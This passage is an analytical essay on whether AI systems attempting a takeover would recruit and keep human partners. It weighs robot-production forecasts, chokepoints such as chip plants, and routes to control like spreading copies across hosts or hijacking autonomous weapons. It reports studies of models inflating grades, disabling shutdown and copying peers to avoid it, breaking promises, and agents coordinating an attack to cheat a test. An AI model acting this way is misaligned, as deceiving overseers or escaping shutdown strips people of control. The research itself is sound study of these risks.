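The historical record is a much poorer guide to how AI systems would treat their partners after winning. Europeans who conquered Mexico, Peru and Bengal wanted the people as well as the territory. An encomienda was worth little without Indians to work and pay tribute, and the East India Company needed people in Bengal to tax. So these conquerors had a reason to keep their subjects alive, whether they had been allies, neutrals or enemies. The survival of native states across central Mexico is therefore weak evidence of gratitude toward allies, and even weaker evidence of what an AI system would do if it had no use for human labor.

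The same demand for labor and tribute led Spain to break some of its promises. It collected tribute from the Tlaxcalans despite their exemption and made them work in Puebla. An AI system that could do all its own work would have no reason to exploit its former partner in these ways. It might leave the partner alone if it did not want the partner's land or energy either.

Cochin is a little closer to the case of an independent AI, because the Portuguese wanted its harbor more than its taxes. But they still depended on local people to grow and deliver the pepper. British colonists in North America often wanted land they could farm themselves, and American governments later removed whole peoples from it, including some that had fought on their side.

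Tlaxcala also faced similar pressure on a smaller scale. Raising cattle took a lot of land but few workers, so ranchers needed the Tlaxcalans less than the officials who collected their tribute did. The Crown's decrees protected the council for another two centuries but did not keep cattle out of the Tlaxcalans' fields.

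## How long AI systems would need human labor, access and legitimacy

Spain wanted the labor and tribute of native Mexicans for three centuries, but AI systems might need human labor for a few decades or only a few years. They might stop needing a human faction's sites or legitimacy well before or well after they stopped needing its workers. Researchers have published forecasts about labor but hardly any about when AI systems would stop needing sites or legitimacy.

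Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives the clearest definition of the point at which AI systems would no longer need human labor. In January 2026, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair whatever broke, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build power plants to run the chips.

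Self-sufficiency is a slightly weaker condition than full independence in Mohseni's sense. AI systems that could survive without people might still produce more with human help, so a human partner could still have useful labor to offer after the systems became self-sufficient. But that labor might stop protecting the partner much earlier. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while people still did key physical tasks, and they could then force those people to work.

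### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra debated when AI would become self-sufficient with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thought it was more likely than not within ten years, and had said in her newsletter that it might happen within five. Lee thought there was less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

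Lee's main reason was that machines take much longer to spread than their early success suggests. Six years before the debate, he had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo has working driverless taxis but will need years to replace most ordinary taxis. Lee expected that even after someone built a robot with all of a human worker's abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce the needed hundred million or more at an acceptable price.

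Cotra thought the robots' brains were a bigger problem than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make robots that already exist useful almost overnight, and factories are already turning out thousands of humanoid robots a year. Lee doubted that present bodies were good enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, and robots still find it difficult to pick something up without crushing it. People can also work for decades, whereas nobody would want a robot that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out. (Lee meant this as an illustration, and neither of them cited measured failure rates for the humanoids now on sale.)

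Lee and Cotra also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thought superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought developing those machines might take decades too.

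Lee's examples are weaker evidence about AI systems that want to stop depending on people. A lunch-delivery company buys another robot only if it will earn back its price, while AI systems in a struggle for control might pay almost anything for one. His point about durability still holds, because a robot that keeps breaking down needs someone to repair it no matter how much its owner will pay. Both forecasts rest on judgment, and Lee described his as a strong intuition. Both forecasters would change their minds if humanoid robots improved much faster or slower than they expected.

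### How many people would still be needed

A fall in the number of people AI systems need matters to a human faction long before that number reaches zero. Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra thought it plausible that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of people. These people would not have to be experts, since AI systems could watch through head-mounted cameras and instruct them through earpieces.

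Lee thought this arrangement might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency but would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Robots might do 99% of the work of mining, logging or repairing cables, but the remaining 1% would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplied something essential, somebody would have to be there when the robots got stuck.

If AI systems needed 20 million workers, only a large country or several smaller ones could supply them, but a company or a political movement might be able to supply 5,000. Cotra noted that a few willing defectors or coerced people would become very important to a takeover if so few workers were needed. As the number falls, small factions become useful as partners but also easier to replace. Most human groups would lose the bargaining power their labor gives them well before AI systems could do without people.

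### How fast factories could build robots

Even if AI systems could control robots perfectly tomorrow, somebody would have to manufacture the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how long this would take. It bases the estimate on how quickly production grew in past emergencies, then checks it against the factories and components that robots require.

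Denain and Rivière estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but they distrusted that trend because it began from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Few of the humanoids could do much useful work.

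In comparable emergencies, such as the Second World War, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter plane production, for example, went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year. Denain and Rivière imagined a similar surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027. If production then grew at historical rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030.

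The estimate based on components was lower. A humanoid's joints contain gear units called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The design in the study uses six reducers of one type. Manufacturers make about 3 million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any, which is about 30 times the output of 2025. They could make many more, but expanding reducer production and building new robot factories would both take time. After allowing for these delays, Denain and Rivière thought that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million was plausible, and that anything above 15 million would require unusual luck.

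By a rough calculation, AI systems that had to replace 20 million workers would need about 6.7 million robots, if each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people. Factories making 10 million robots a year would produce that many in eight months, while factories making 1.5 million a year would take almost four and a half years. If production reached one of these rates at the end of 2030, the robots would be ready in 2031 at the higher rate or 2035 at the lower. These dates assume that robots able to do the work exist by the end of 2027, which Denain and Rivière used as an example and did not predict.

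The dates also assume that the robots don't wear out. The largest fleet that factories can sustain is their yearly output multiplied by each robot's lifespan in years, as the table shows.

| Robots made each year | Fleet if each lasts 1 year | Fleet if each lasts 3 years | Fleet if each lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | 15 million |
| 3 million | 3 million | 9 million | 30 million |
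| 10 million | 10 million | 30 million | 100 million |

At 1.5 million robots a year, the fleet would reach 6.7 million only if each robot lasted at least about four and a half years. The disagreement between Cotra and Lee therefore depends as much on how long robots last as on what their hands can do.

Building these replacements would take relatively few workers. Denain and Rivière estimated that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 very large factories, with 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. The estimate excludes the people who make the components. A country of modest size could probably supply the factory staff, and so help make workers in other countries unnecessary.

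### From directed workers to robot factories

Denain and Rivière assumed that human engineers and managers would run the expansion, and they mostly left out robots that build other robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note, focuses on what happens when AI systems direct the work and robots gradually take it over.

In Forethought's first stage, AI systems direct human workers, which Forethought estimates could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive, better management might triple what firms produce, and the number of manual workers might double as people who lost office jobs to AI took up physical work. Human labor would be worth more to AI systems at this stage than it is now. But because the AI systems would supply most of the skill, one able-bodied worker could easily replace another, and a faction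 that offered ordinary labor would gain little from the increase in output.

In the second stage, robots build the factories that build more robots. Forethought estimated in two ways how quickly the number of robots would double at first. The first estimate starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. At that rate, factories could double themselves in about two years, and Forethought thought abundant AI management could make this two to four times faster. The second compares a robot's price of about $100,000 with the $240,000 it might earn in a year by working day and night. The robot could pay for itself in five months, but building new factories that quickly would be so expensive that one to two years is more realistic, or about half that without the cost of human planners. Both methods suggest an initial doubling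 time of about a year or less, compared with six years for the last doubling of the world's robots.

If robots doubled every year, they could go from doing 10% of the necessary work to 80% in three years, and would take over the rest about four months later. A human faction still doing most of the work might think it had plenty of time to renegotiate. Lee thinks the last part would be much slower, because the remaining jobs would be the ones robots do worst. Forethought's calculation can't show whether Lee is right, because it assumes that AI systems can already control robots as well as people control their bodies.

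Forethought's third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Forethought suggests, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, that these machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks. Human labor would be worthless to AI systems by then, but the analogy doesn't show when the stage would begin.

### What AI agents hire people to do now

AI systems already recruit human workers, although on a tiny scale. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise paid tasks to people. The first listings included holding up a sign in public and collecting a package from a post office, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which describes the site as probably a gimmick.

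RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but there is little sign that many of them have found work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings on February 20. About a third had come through connections meant for software, though a person could have been behind any of them. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those listed no hired worker. At the end of May, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 779 listings, almost all from the same site. Nearly half required physical action. Only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and requesters had already canceled more than half of the 779. A WIRED reporter offered himself for five dollars an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

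The listings are better evidence of what AI systems would have to pay for simple labor. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median offer of $25 per worker and a median of 29 applications per listing. They also found that workers could see the task but not its purpose, and had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was human. Workers hired this way by AI systems planning a takeover would be helping without knowing it.

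An AI agent that runs a shop in San Francisco comes closer to being a real employer. The startup Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and told it to run the shop at a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff, sometimes without mentioning that it was AI. But The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer. In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended the dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own attendance policy, and people reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

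Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm, where the agent ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove (Willison, 2026). Agents that make mistakes like this are far from being able to run a power station, but they can already find people and give them instructions. That is most of what AI systems would need to do at the start of Forethought's first stage.

### Sites and supplies that few groups control

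In Mohseni's model, a small group that controls a bottleneck can bargain much better than a large group that offers ordinary labor. Chip production is the best real example. Cotra called the Taiwanese company TSMC the bottleneck in making AI chips, even though companies such as Google design their own. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips use.

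If AI systems quarreled with the people who keep TSMC's plants running, they might have no other supplier. Taking the plants by force might not help, because the staff could disable the machines or refuse to explain them. Lee's thought experiment suggests that outsiders might need years to get the plants working again.

Controlling a supply that AI systems need gives a human partner less protection if cutting it off would take a long time to hurt them. Chips keep working after the factory that made them has closed. If a tenth failed each year and none were replaced, AI systems would still have 59% of their chips after five years. A partner that stopped making chips could prevent AI systems from growing but could not quickly defeat them. Cutting off electricity would hurt them at once, but power stations are much more common than advanced chip plants, and AI systems with time to prepare could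 build their own. A partner is therefore unlikely to control a supply that AI systems would need immediately and struggle to get elsewhere.

The host of the AI systems' computers is an exception. It could switch the systems off immediately, and they might not be able to move to enough other computers in time. This is probably the strongest physical access a partner could have, but the leverage it gives would last only until the AI systems had spread their copies among several hosts, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

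AI systems that needed more electricity would also face bottlenecks. Three manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 buyers were waiting years for new ones. AI systems could instead use solar panels and batteries, which many more companies make, though China dominates the production of both.

Territory matters because some countries can build much faster than others. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China, if money were no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States might take six to ten months. China also has many of the companies that supply and assemble robot parts, close enough together to improve their designs quickly. Permission to build in China could save more than a year for AI systems trying to grow before a rival overtook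 them.

Some bottlenecks would last longer than others. Makers of robot reducers work to within micrometers and don't need clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière thought reducer output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. A country whose leverage depended on reducers might lose it within a few years. Chipmakers work to within nanometers and rely on knowledge that is much harder to copy, but even they could lose their leverage before any takeover. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make and governments want plants at home, and each new plant outside Taiwan would give AI systems another possible partner.

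Neither Cotra nor Lee separately estimated when these bottlenecks would end. Cotra wanted somebody to map the whole process of making and running AI systems, including how many people work at each step and what they do. Without that map, it is hard to say even which groups could stop the process today.

### Offices, signatures and commands

AI systems can already do much of the work of running an organization, but people are still legally responsible for it. An AI system generally cannot own property, hold public office or sign a contract in its own name. People at Andon Labs helped with signing the lease before the AI system Luna could open its shop, and one of the founders said Luna sometimes struggled with permits (SFist, 2026).

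A human partner who only provides a signature has little leverage, because almost any adult can sign a lease and the signer need not know who will benefit. Public officials are harder to replace. A president can order soldiers to stay in their barracks, and a minister can approve a data center that local officials would have blocked. Public consent is even more valuable, but no faction can fully deliver it. A government that openly sided with AI systems might lose much of the consent that made it worth recruiting.

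Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups describes how the need for human cooperation could end. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which is one reason coups there are rare. Advanced AI could do the work of all three groups, and strikes and disobedience would then have little effect.

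The change would probably begin in the armed forces. Countries that feared falling behind their rivals would hurry to deploy autonomous weapons, and a head of state could argue that the weapons should obey him because he already commands the army. He would not need to automate the whole army to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

The study covers human usurpers, whose position differs from that of misaligned AI systems. A president who plans a coup already holds the office that lets him put machines under his command, whereas AI systems would have to gain control of them in some other way. Three of the four military routes Forethought describes (a flawed chain of command, hidden loyalties and hacking) require the state to have deployed autonomous weapons first. AI systems that followed one of these routes would need human officials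 to approve the weapons, though the officials could help unwittingly, thinking they were defending their country. The fourth route, building a new force in secret, needs no official approval but does need factories.

Legitimacy is therefore most useful to AI systems before they have an army of their own. Afterwards they could enforce their decisions without approval from anyone with authority. But they might still need millions of people to run mines and power stations, and people forced to work can do it badly or sabotage it. A human government could then be useful because people might work better for a familiar government that told them life would go on as before, much as many Andeans obeyed Manco Inca when they would not have obeyed Pizarro.

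As long as AI systems depended on a large human workforce, they would have some reason to keep a leader the workers accepted, though they might not need one if they could persuade the workers directly. If governments let AI systems own property and make contracts, as some legal scholars have proposed for peaceful reasons, the systems would no longer need humans to sign for them.

Forethought gives no date for when AI systems could do without human labor, access and legitimacy. In April 2025 it noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years. That forecast is about capability, and no comparable forecast exists for the political question of when a government would trust AI systems with its army or its citizens would accept their authority.

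### Which need might end first

AI systems could stop needing human labor, access and legitimacy in almost any order. AI systems that gained control of an automated army in 2032 might stop needing official approval years before robots could run a chip plant. If robots spread quickly through industry while governments kept human soldiers, a general might still be a valuable partner after most workers had lost their leverage. The table gives the best available estimate for each contribution. All the dates rest on judgment, although counts of factories and components support the figures for robot production.

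| Contribution | Who holds it | What would end the need | Best current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Tens of millions of workers, most of whom others could replace | Durable robots that can do and repair everything in the AI supply chain | Even odds in under 10 years on one forecast and in 50 years on another |
| Physical access | A few chip and equipment makers, the hosts of the AI systems' computers, and states where factories go up quickly | New plants elsewhere, copies of the AI systems on many hosts, or AI systems that have learned the specialists' skills | None for chips or power; output of robot reducers might grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged |
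| Legitimacy | Officeholders, commanders and governments that people obey | An army that obeys the AI systems, together with an end to their need for willing workers | None; AI might plausibly surpass human experts by 2030 to 2035, but this does not date its political acceptance |

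## How present AI systems and people choose partners

A human faction could have everything AI systems needed and still not become their partner, because the systems might prefer one another or people might refuse to deal with machines. Nobody has watched AI systems choose allies for a bid for power, but researchers have watched them form teams to answer questions, choose between texts written by people and by AI, and break rules to save another AI system from shutdown. Researchers have also watched people choose between human and AI partners with a few pounds at stake.

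### Teams of language models

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six AI agents sort themselves into teams. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 and two on Llama 3, all language models from 2024. Each agent had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and the agents were given one question to work on per episode. In each round, they said whether they wanted to change teams, and one of them could move. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

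Guo and colleagues called the result stable if no agent preferred another team or working alone. When they assigned teams at random, 28.3% of episodes ended in a stable arrangement. Asking the agents for their preferences raised the figure to 41.8%, and prompting them to reason step by step raised it to 58.4%. A more detailed prompt that had each agent consider who had which skills and how much effort a larger team would take to coordinate raised it to 73.2%.

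The agents' main problem was inconsistency. With the simple prompt, they gave the same answer to a repeated question only 64% of the time, so some of them kept joining and leaving the same team. Larger groups were also less stable, with the share of stable episodes falling from 82% with four agents to 57% with ten, even with the detailed prompt. A large conspiracy of such agents would have trouble staying together, although newer models are probably more consistent.

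The experiment is weaker evidence that AI systems can find the coalition that serves them best. The researchers scored a team by its best member's ability in each skill, subtracted a penalty that rose with the team's size, and divided the result equally. An agent would get at least 0.51 by working alone and at most 0.20 in any team, according to that formula and the scores they list. An agent that cared only about its own payoff should therefore never have joined a team, yet the teams averaged about two members. "Stable" meant only that the agents said they were content, even if they had chosen badly. Riker's theory assumes much better judgment than these agents showed.

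Agents running on different companies' models formed teams. Mixed groups reached stability less often than groups of only GPT-4 or only Claude agents, but they answered more questions correctly. This is some evidence that AI systems from different makers could work together. It can't show whether they would exclude people, because no people took part. Guo and colleagues cite a study of Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, but it doesn't settle this either, because it uses language models only to detect alliances in what players write.

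Joining a team is also easier than staying loyal to it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading language models easily break public promises when it is in their interest. That supports the view that AI systems would drop human partners, but it would also give such systems reason to distrust one another.

### A taste for AI-written text

AI systems might favor other AI systems without planning to. In an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, five language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

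A human faction would be at a disadvantage if AI systems judged offers of alliance in the same way. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found little sign that the models favored their own kind. If they had, each might have preferred its own writing more strongly than the other models did. The difference averaged 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both made by OpenAI, also showed no special preference for each other's writing.

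The models probably favored the same style of writing. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher marks to text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers preferred scientific papers written by AI, which were shorter than the human ones and used longer words and a more varied vocabulary. But in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), an AI judge showed no strong preference for human documents that one of Google's Gemini models had rewritten.

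A faction could get around a preference for style by having a language model write its offers. Many of the choices were also too inconsistent to count as preferences. In the runs that recorded the order of the two descriptions, a model typically made about 40% of its decisions by position, choosing the first text or the second regardless of which one the AI had written.

Language models also favor AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only the job title to one related to AI raised models' salary estimates by about 10%. When people asked for advice on investments, careers or studies, the models usually ranked AI first if they mentioned it at all. A government that relied on such advice might become dependent on AI sooner, but the finding is not evidence about whether an AI system would choose AI allies.

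### Breaking rules for a colleague

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, came closer to testing loyalty. They gave an AI model an office task that would lead to another model's shutdown if done honestly. In one version, the first model graded the second model's work, which was too poor to pass. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other one. Some inflated the grade or turned off the shutdown mechanism, and others copied the model facing shutdown to a different computer.

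Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models had only read documents about their past work with it. They protected the other model even when the documents described it as uncooperative, but they did so more often when it was cooperative, in up to 99% of runs.

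*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, tested the same behavior with a person in place of the endangered model. It gave four models a human colleague who would lose their job after a low grade. The models broke the rules for the human about as often as they did for the AI, and the replication concluded that the behavior did not seem to reflect a special loyalty to AI.

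The comparison could have missed a modest difference. The paper gives the number of runs in each condition as 50 in one place and 100 in another. Even with 100 runs per condition, chance could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points in a single comparison if the models broke the rules half the time. The stakes also differed, since losing a job is less final than a permanent shutdown. No model had to choose between saving a person and saving another AI.

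Still, the replication counts against the claim that AI systems would ally only with one another. It also somewhat supports the claim that they would keep their human partners, because the models protected colleagues whose work had just failed a test. They seemed to respond more to a good past relationship than to future usefulness. But the models did not have much to gain from betraying their colleagues, whereas AI systems would have much to gain from betraying their partners after a takeover. Within one family of models, the smaller ones generally protected their colleagues more often, so the behavior might fade before AI systems became strong enough to lead a coalition.

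The models also deceived or disobeyed the people who assigned the task, whether to protect a human or an AI. An AI system's loyalty to a few people it has worked with could therefore help it form a faction with them against the rest. Some Claude models were more open and refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. They were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They were trying to learn how the test would score them so that they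 could cheat.

The agents knew the attack was outside their assignment. METR found that they joined partly because they thought the research would be useful to many of them and partly because they were inclined to help their "peers." Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent that coordinated much of the work appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments. The recruiters told some of them that they had nothing to lose because they could no longer earn a passing score. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, although the group had not betrayed them. Mohseni's model predicts that AI systems would choose human partners in a similar way, since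 the faction with the worst alternative will accept the least.

At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader asked for that agent's name so that people could honor it. The agent did not stop the others, however, and the people running the test did not stop them until the attack was well under way.

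The attack shows that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers against their developer's instructions, which supports the case for an alliance among AI systems. But the main model was an unreleased OpenAI model, so many of the agents were copies of one another. They also had the same kind of task and could share a successful method of cheating without leaving less for anyone else. Even so, they sometimes clashed over shared tools.

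The agents also were not deciding whether to take on a human partner. When they needed outside resources, they could take them. For example, they ran programs on computing space rented by a cloud company's customer, who was a victim rather than an ally. If AI systems can get what they need by breaking in, they have less reason to offer anyone a share.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they considered often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so the report can't show how the agents would have responded to a proposal to seize power.

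### People choosing between a person and a bot

People's reluctance to work with AI can disappear quickly when AI partners pay better. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 975 people from Britain and the United States. In each round, one player received 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. If the player gave them away, the points tripled to 30, and the candidate decided how many to return.

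Before choosing, the player could ask both candidates a question, and many candidates answered with a promise. Half of the candidates in the mixed groups were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19 points on average and the human candidates 11, so the player made a profit of about 9 points with a bot and little more than 1 with a person. The bots also kept their promises more reliably.

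The players in this experiment did not know which candidates were bots, and they chose bots and people about equally often. They credited people with some of the bots' generosity and blamed bots for some of the people's selfishness.

In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues labeled the bots for some groups. At first, the labels made players less likely to choose bots. In the first two rounds, players chose a person 53% of the time and a bot 36%, although they didn't expect the bots to return less. In the second half of the ten-round game, they chose a bot 54% of the time and a person 39%. A third experiment with 18 rounds gave much the same result. Players there eventually chose bots more often than people even without labels, but by then some had stopped trusting anyone and kept their points.

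In the ten-round game with labels, the human candidates did little to win players back from the bots. They returned less as players turned to the bots, and keeping more each time made up for being chosen less often. A candidate who returned more would have improved the reputation of all the human candidates but paid for it alone. Human factions competing with AI systems for allies could face the same problem, since each would prefer that others make the generous offers.

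These results support the claim that AI systems could recruit people, provided that they had time to build a record of keeping promises. An AI system that needed help within days might do better to hide that it was an AI, while one that could afford several rounds of small payments might do better to disclose it, because its partners would then know whom to credit. The players' reluctance to choose AI partners lasted only a few rounds, which gives little support to Patel's hope that governments would refuse a rogue AI's offer. But a government might be more cautious, because it would be risking its country rather than a bonus of at most £9.

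The bots' honesty is less informative about whether AI systems keep promises they could safely break. Nobody could punish a particular bot for keeping all 30 points, because the players were anonymous and met new candidates each round. But the bots had no use for the points and no memory of earlier rounds, and they ran on a model that its developer had trained to be agreeable.

### Persuasion, payment and joining

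AI systems can persuade or pay people who don't know whom they are helping, so success at either is better evidence that they could recruit unwitting helpers than junior partners. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, some players could not identify the bots and were responding to persuasive messages and past payments. Others saw labels identifying the bots and knowingly chose an AI over a person, who then earned nothing in that round. These players sided with a machine against another human in a small way, but the bot had not asked them to harm anyone. They could also go back to human partners in the next round, whereas a government that gave rogue AI systems a base might not be able to reverse its decision.

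### An experiment with a real choice

A simple game could test partner choice directly. Suppose an AI system has 40 units of strength, while a person and an AI system from a different company have 30 each. Any side with more than 50 units wins a prize. The first AI can win with either player, so their strength gives it no reason to prefer one. It negotiates with both, chooses a partner and promises that partner a share of the prize.

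The researchers would label the players correctly in some games and swap the labels in others. They would also have the same language model rewrite every message, so that a preference for AI-written text would not be mistaken for a preference for AI partners. They would need to assign the first AI a goal that the prize could advance, since otherwise it would lose nothing by being generous.

After the coalition wins, the first AI decides how much of the promised share to hand over. In half of the games its strength stays at 40, and a partner that didn't receive its share can switch sides and take the prize away. In the other half its strength rises to 60, and it no longer needs anyone. The table shows which result would support each of the four answers to the opening question.

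| Answer | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI systems would recruit people | The first AI chooses the person about as often as the equally strong AI |
| AI systems would ally only with one another | It chooses whichever player has the AI label, even when the label is false |
| AI systems would drop human partners | It pays a human partner at 40 units but not at 60 |
| AI systems would keep human partners | It pays a human partner the promised share at both 40 and 60 |

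A second version would replace the other AI with another person, so that the two people could win together with 60 units. Each could side with the AI or with the other person. Some participants would know that the AI was trying to beat the humans, while others would think they were doing a paid task for an unnamed employer. Comparing the two groups would show how many people would knowingly join an AI and how many would only help one without realizing it.

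By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 390 choices in each condition to detect a change from 50% to 60% in how often the AI chose a person. Those choices should come from many models. Żatuchin calculated that, in an experiment like Laurito's, testing eight models with 200 trials per pairing would detect a small bias about as reliably as testing five models with 3,000. Potter and colleagues have already begun such experiments with a forced choice between an AI colleague and a human partner, according to the replication of their work.

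An AI system that recognized the game as a test might pay its human partners in order to look trustworthy, so broken promises would be stronger evidence about it than kept ones.
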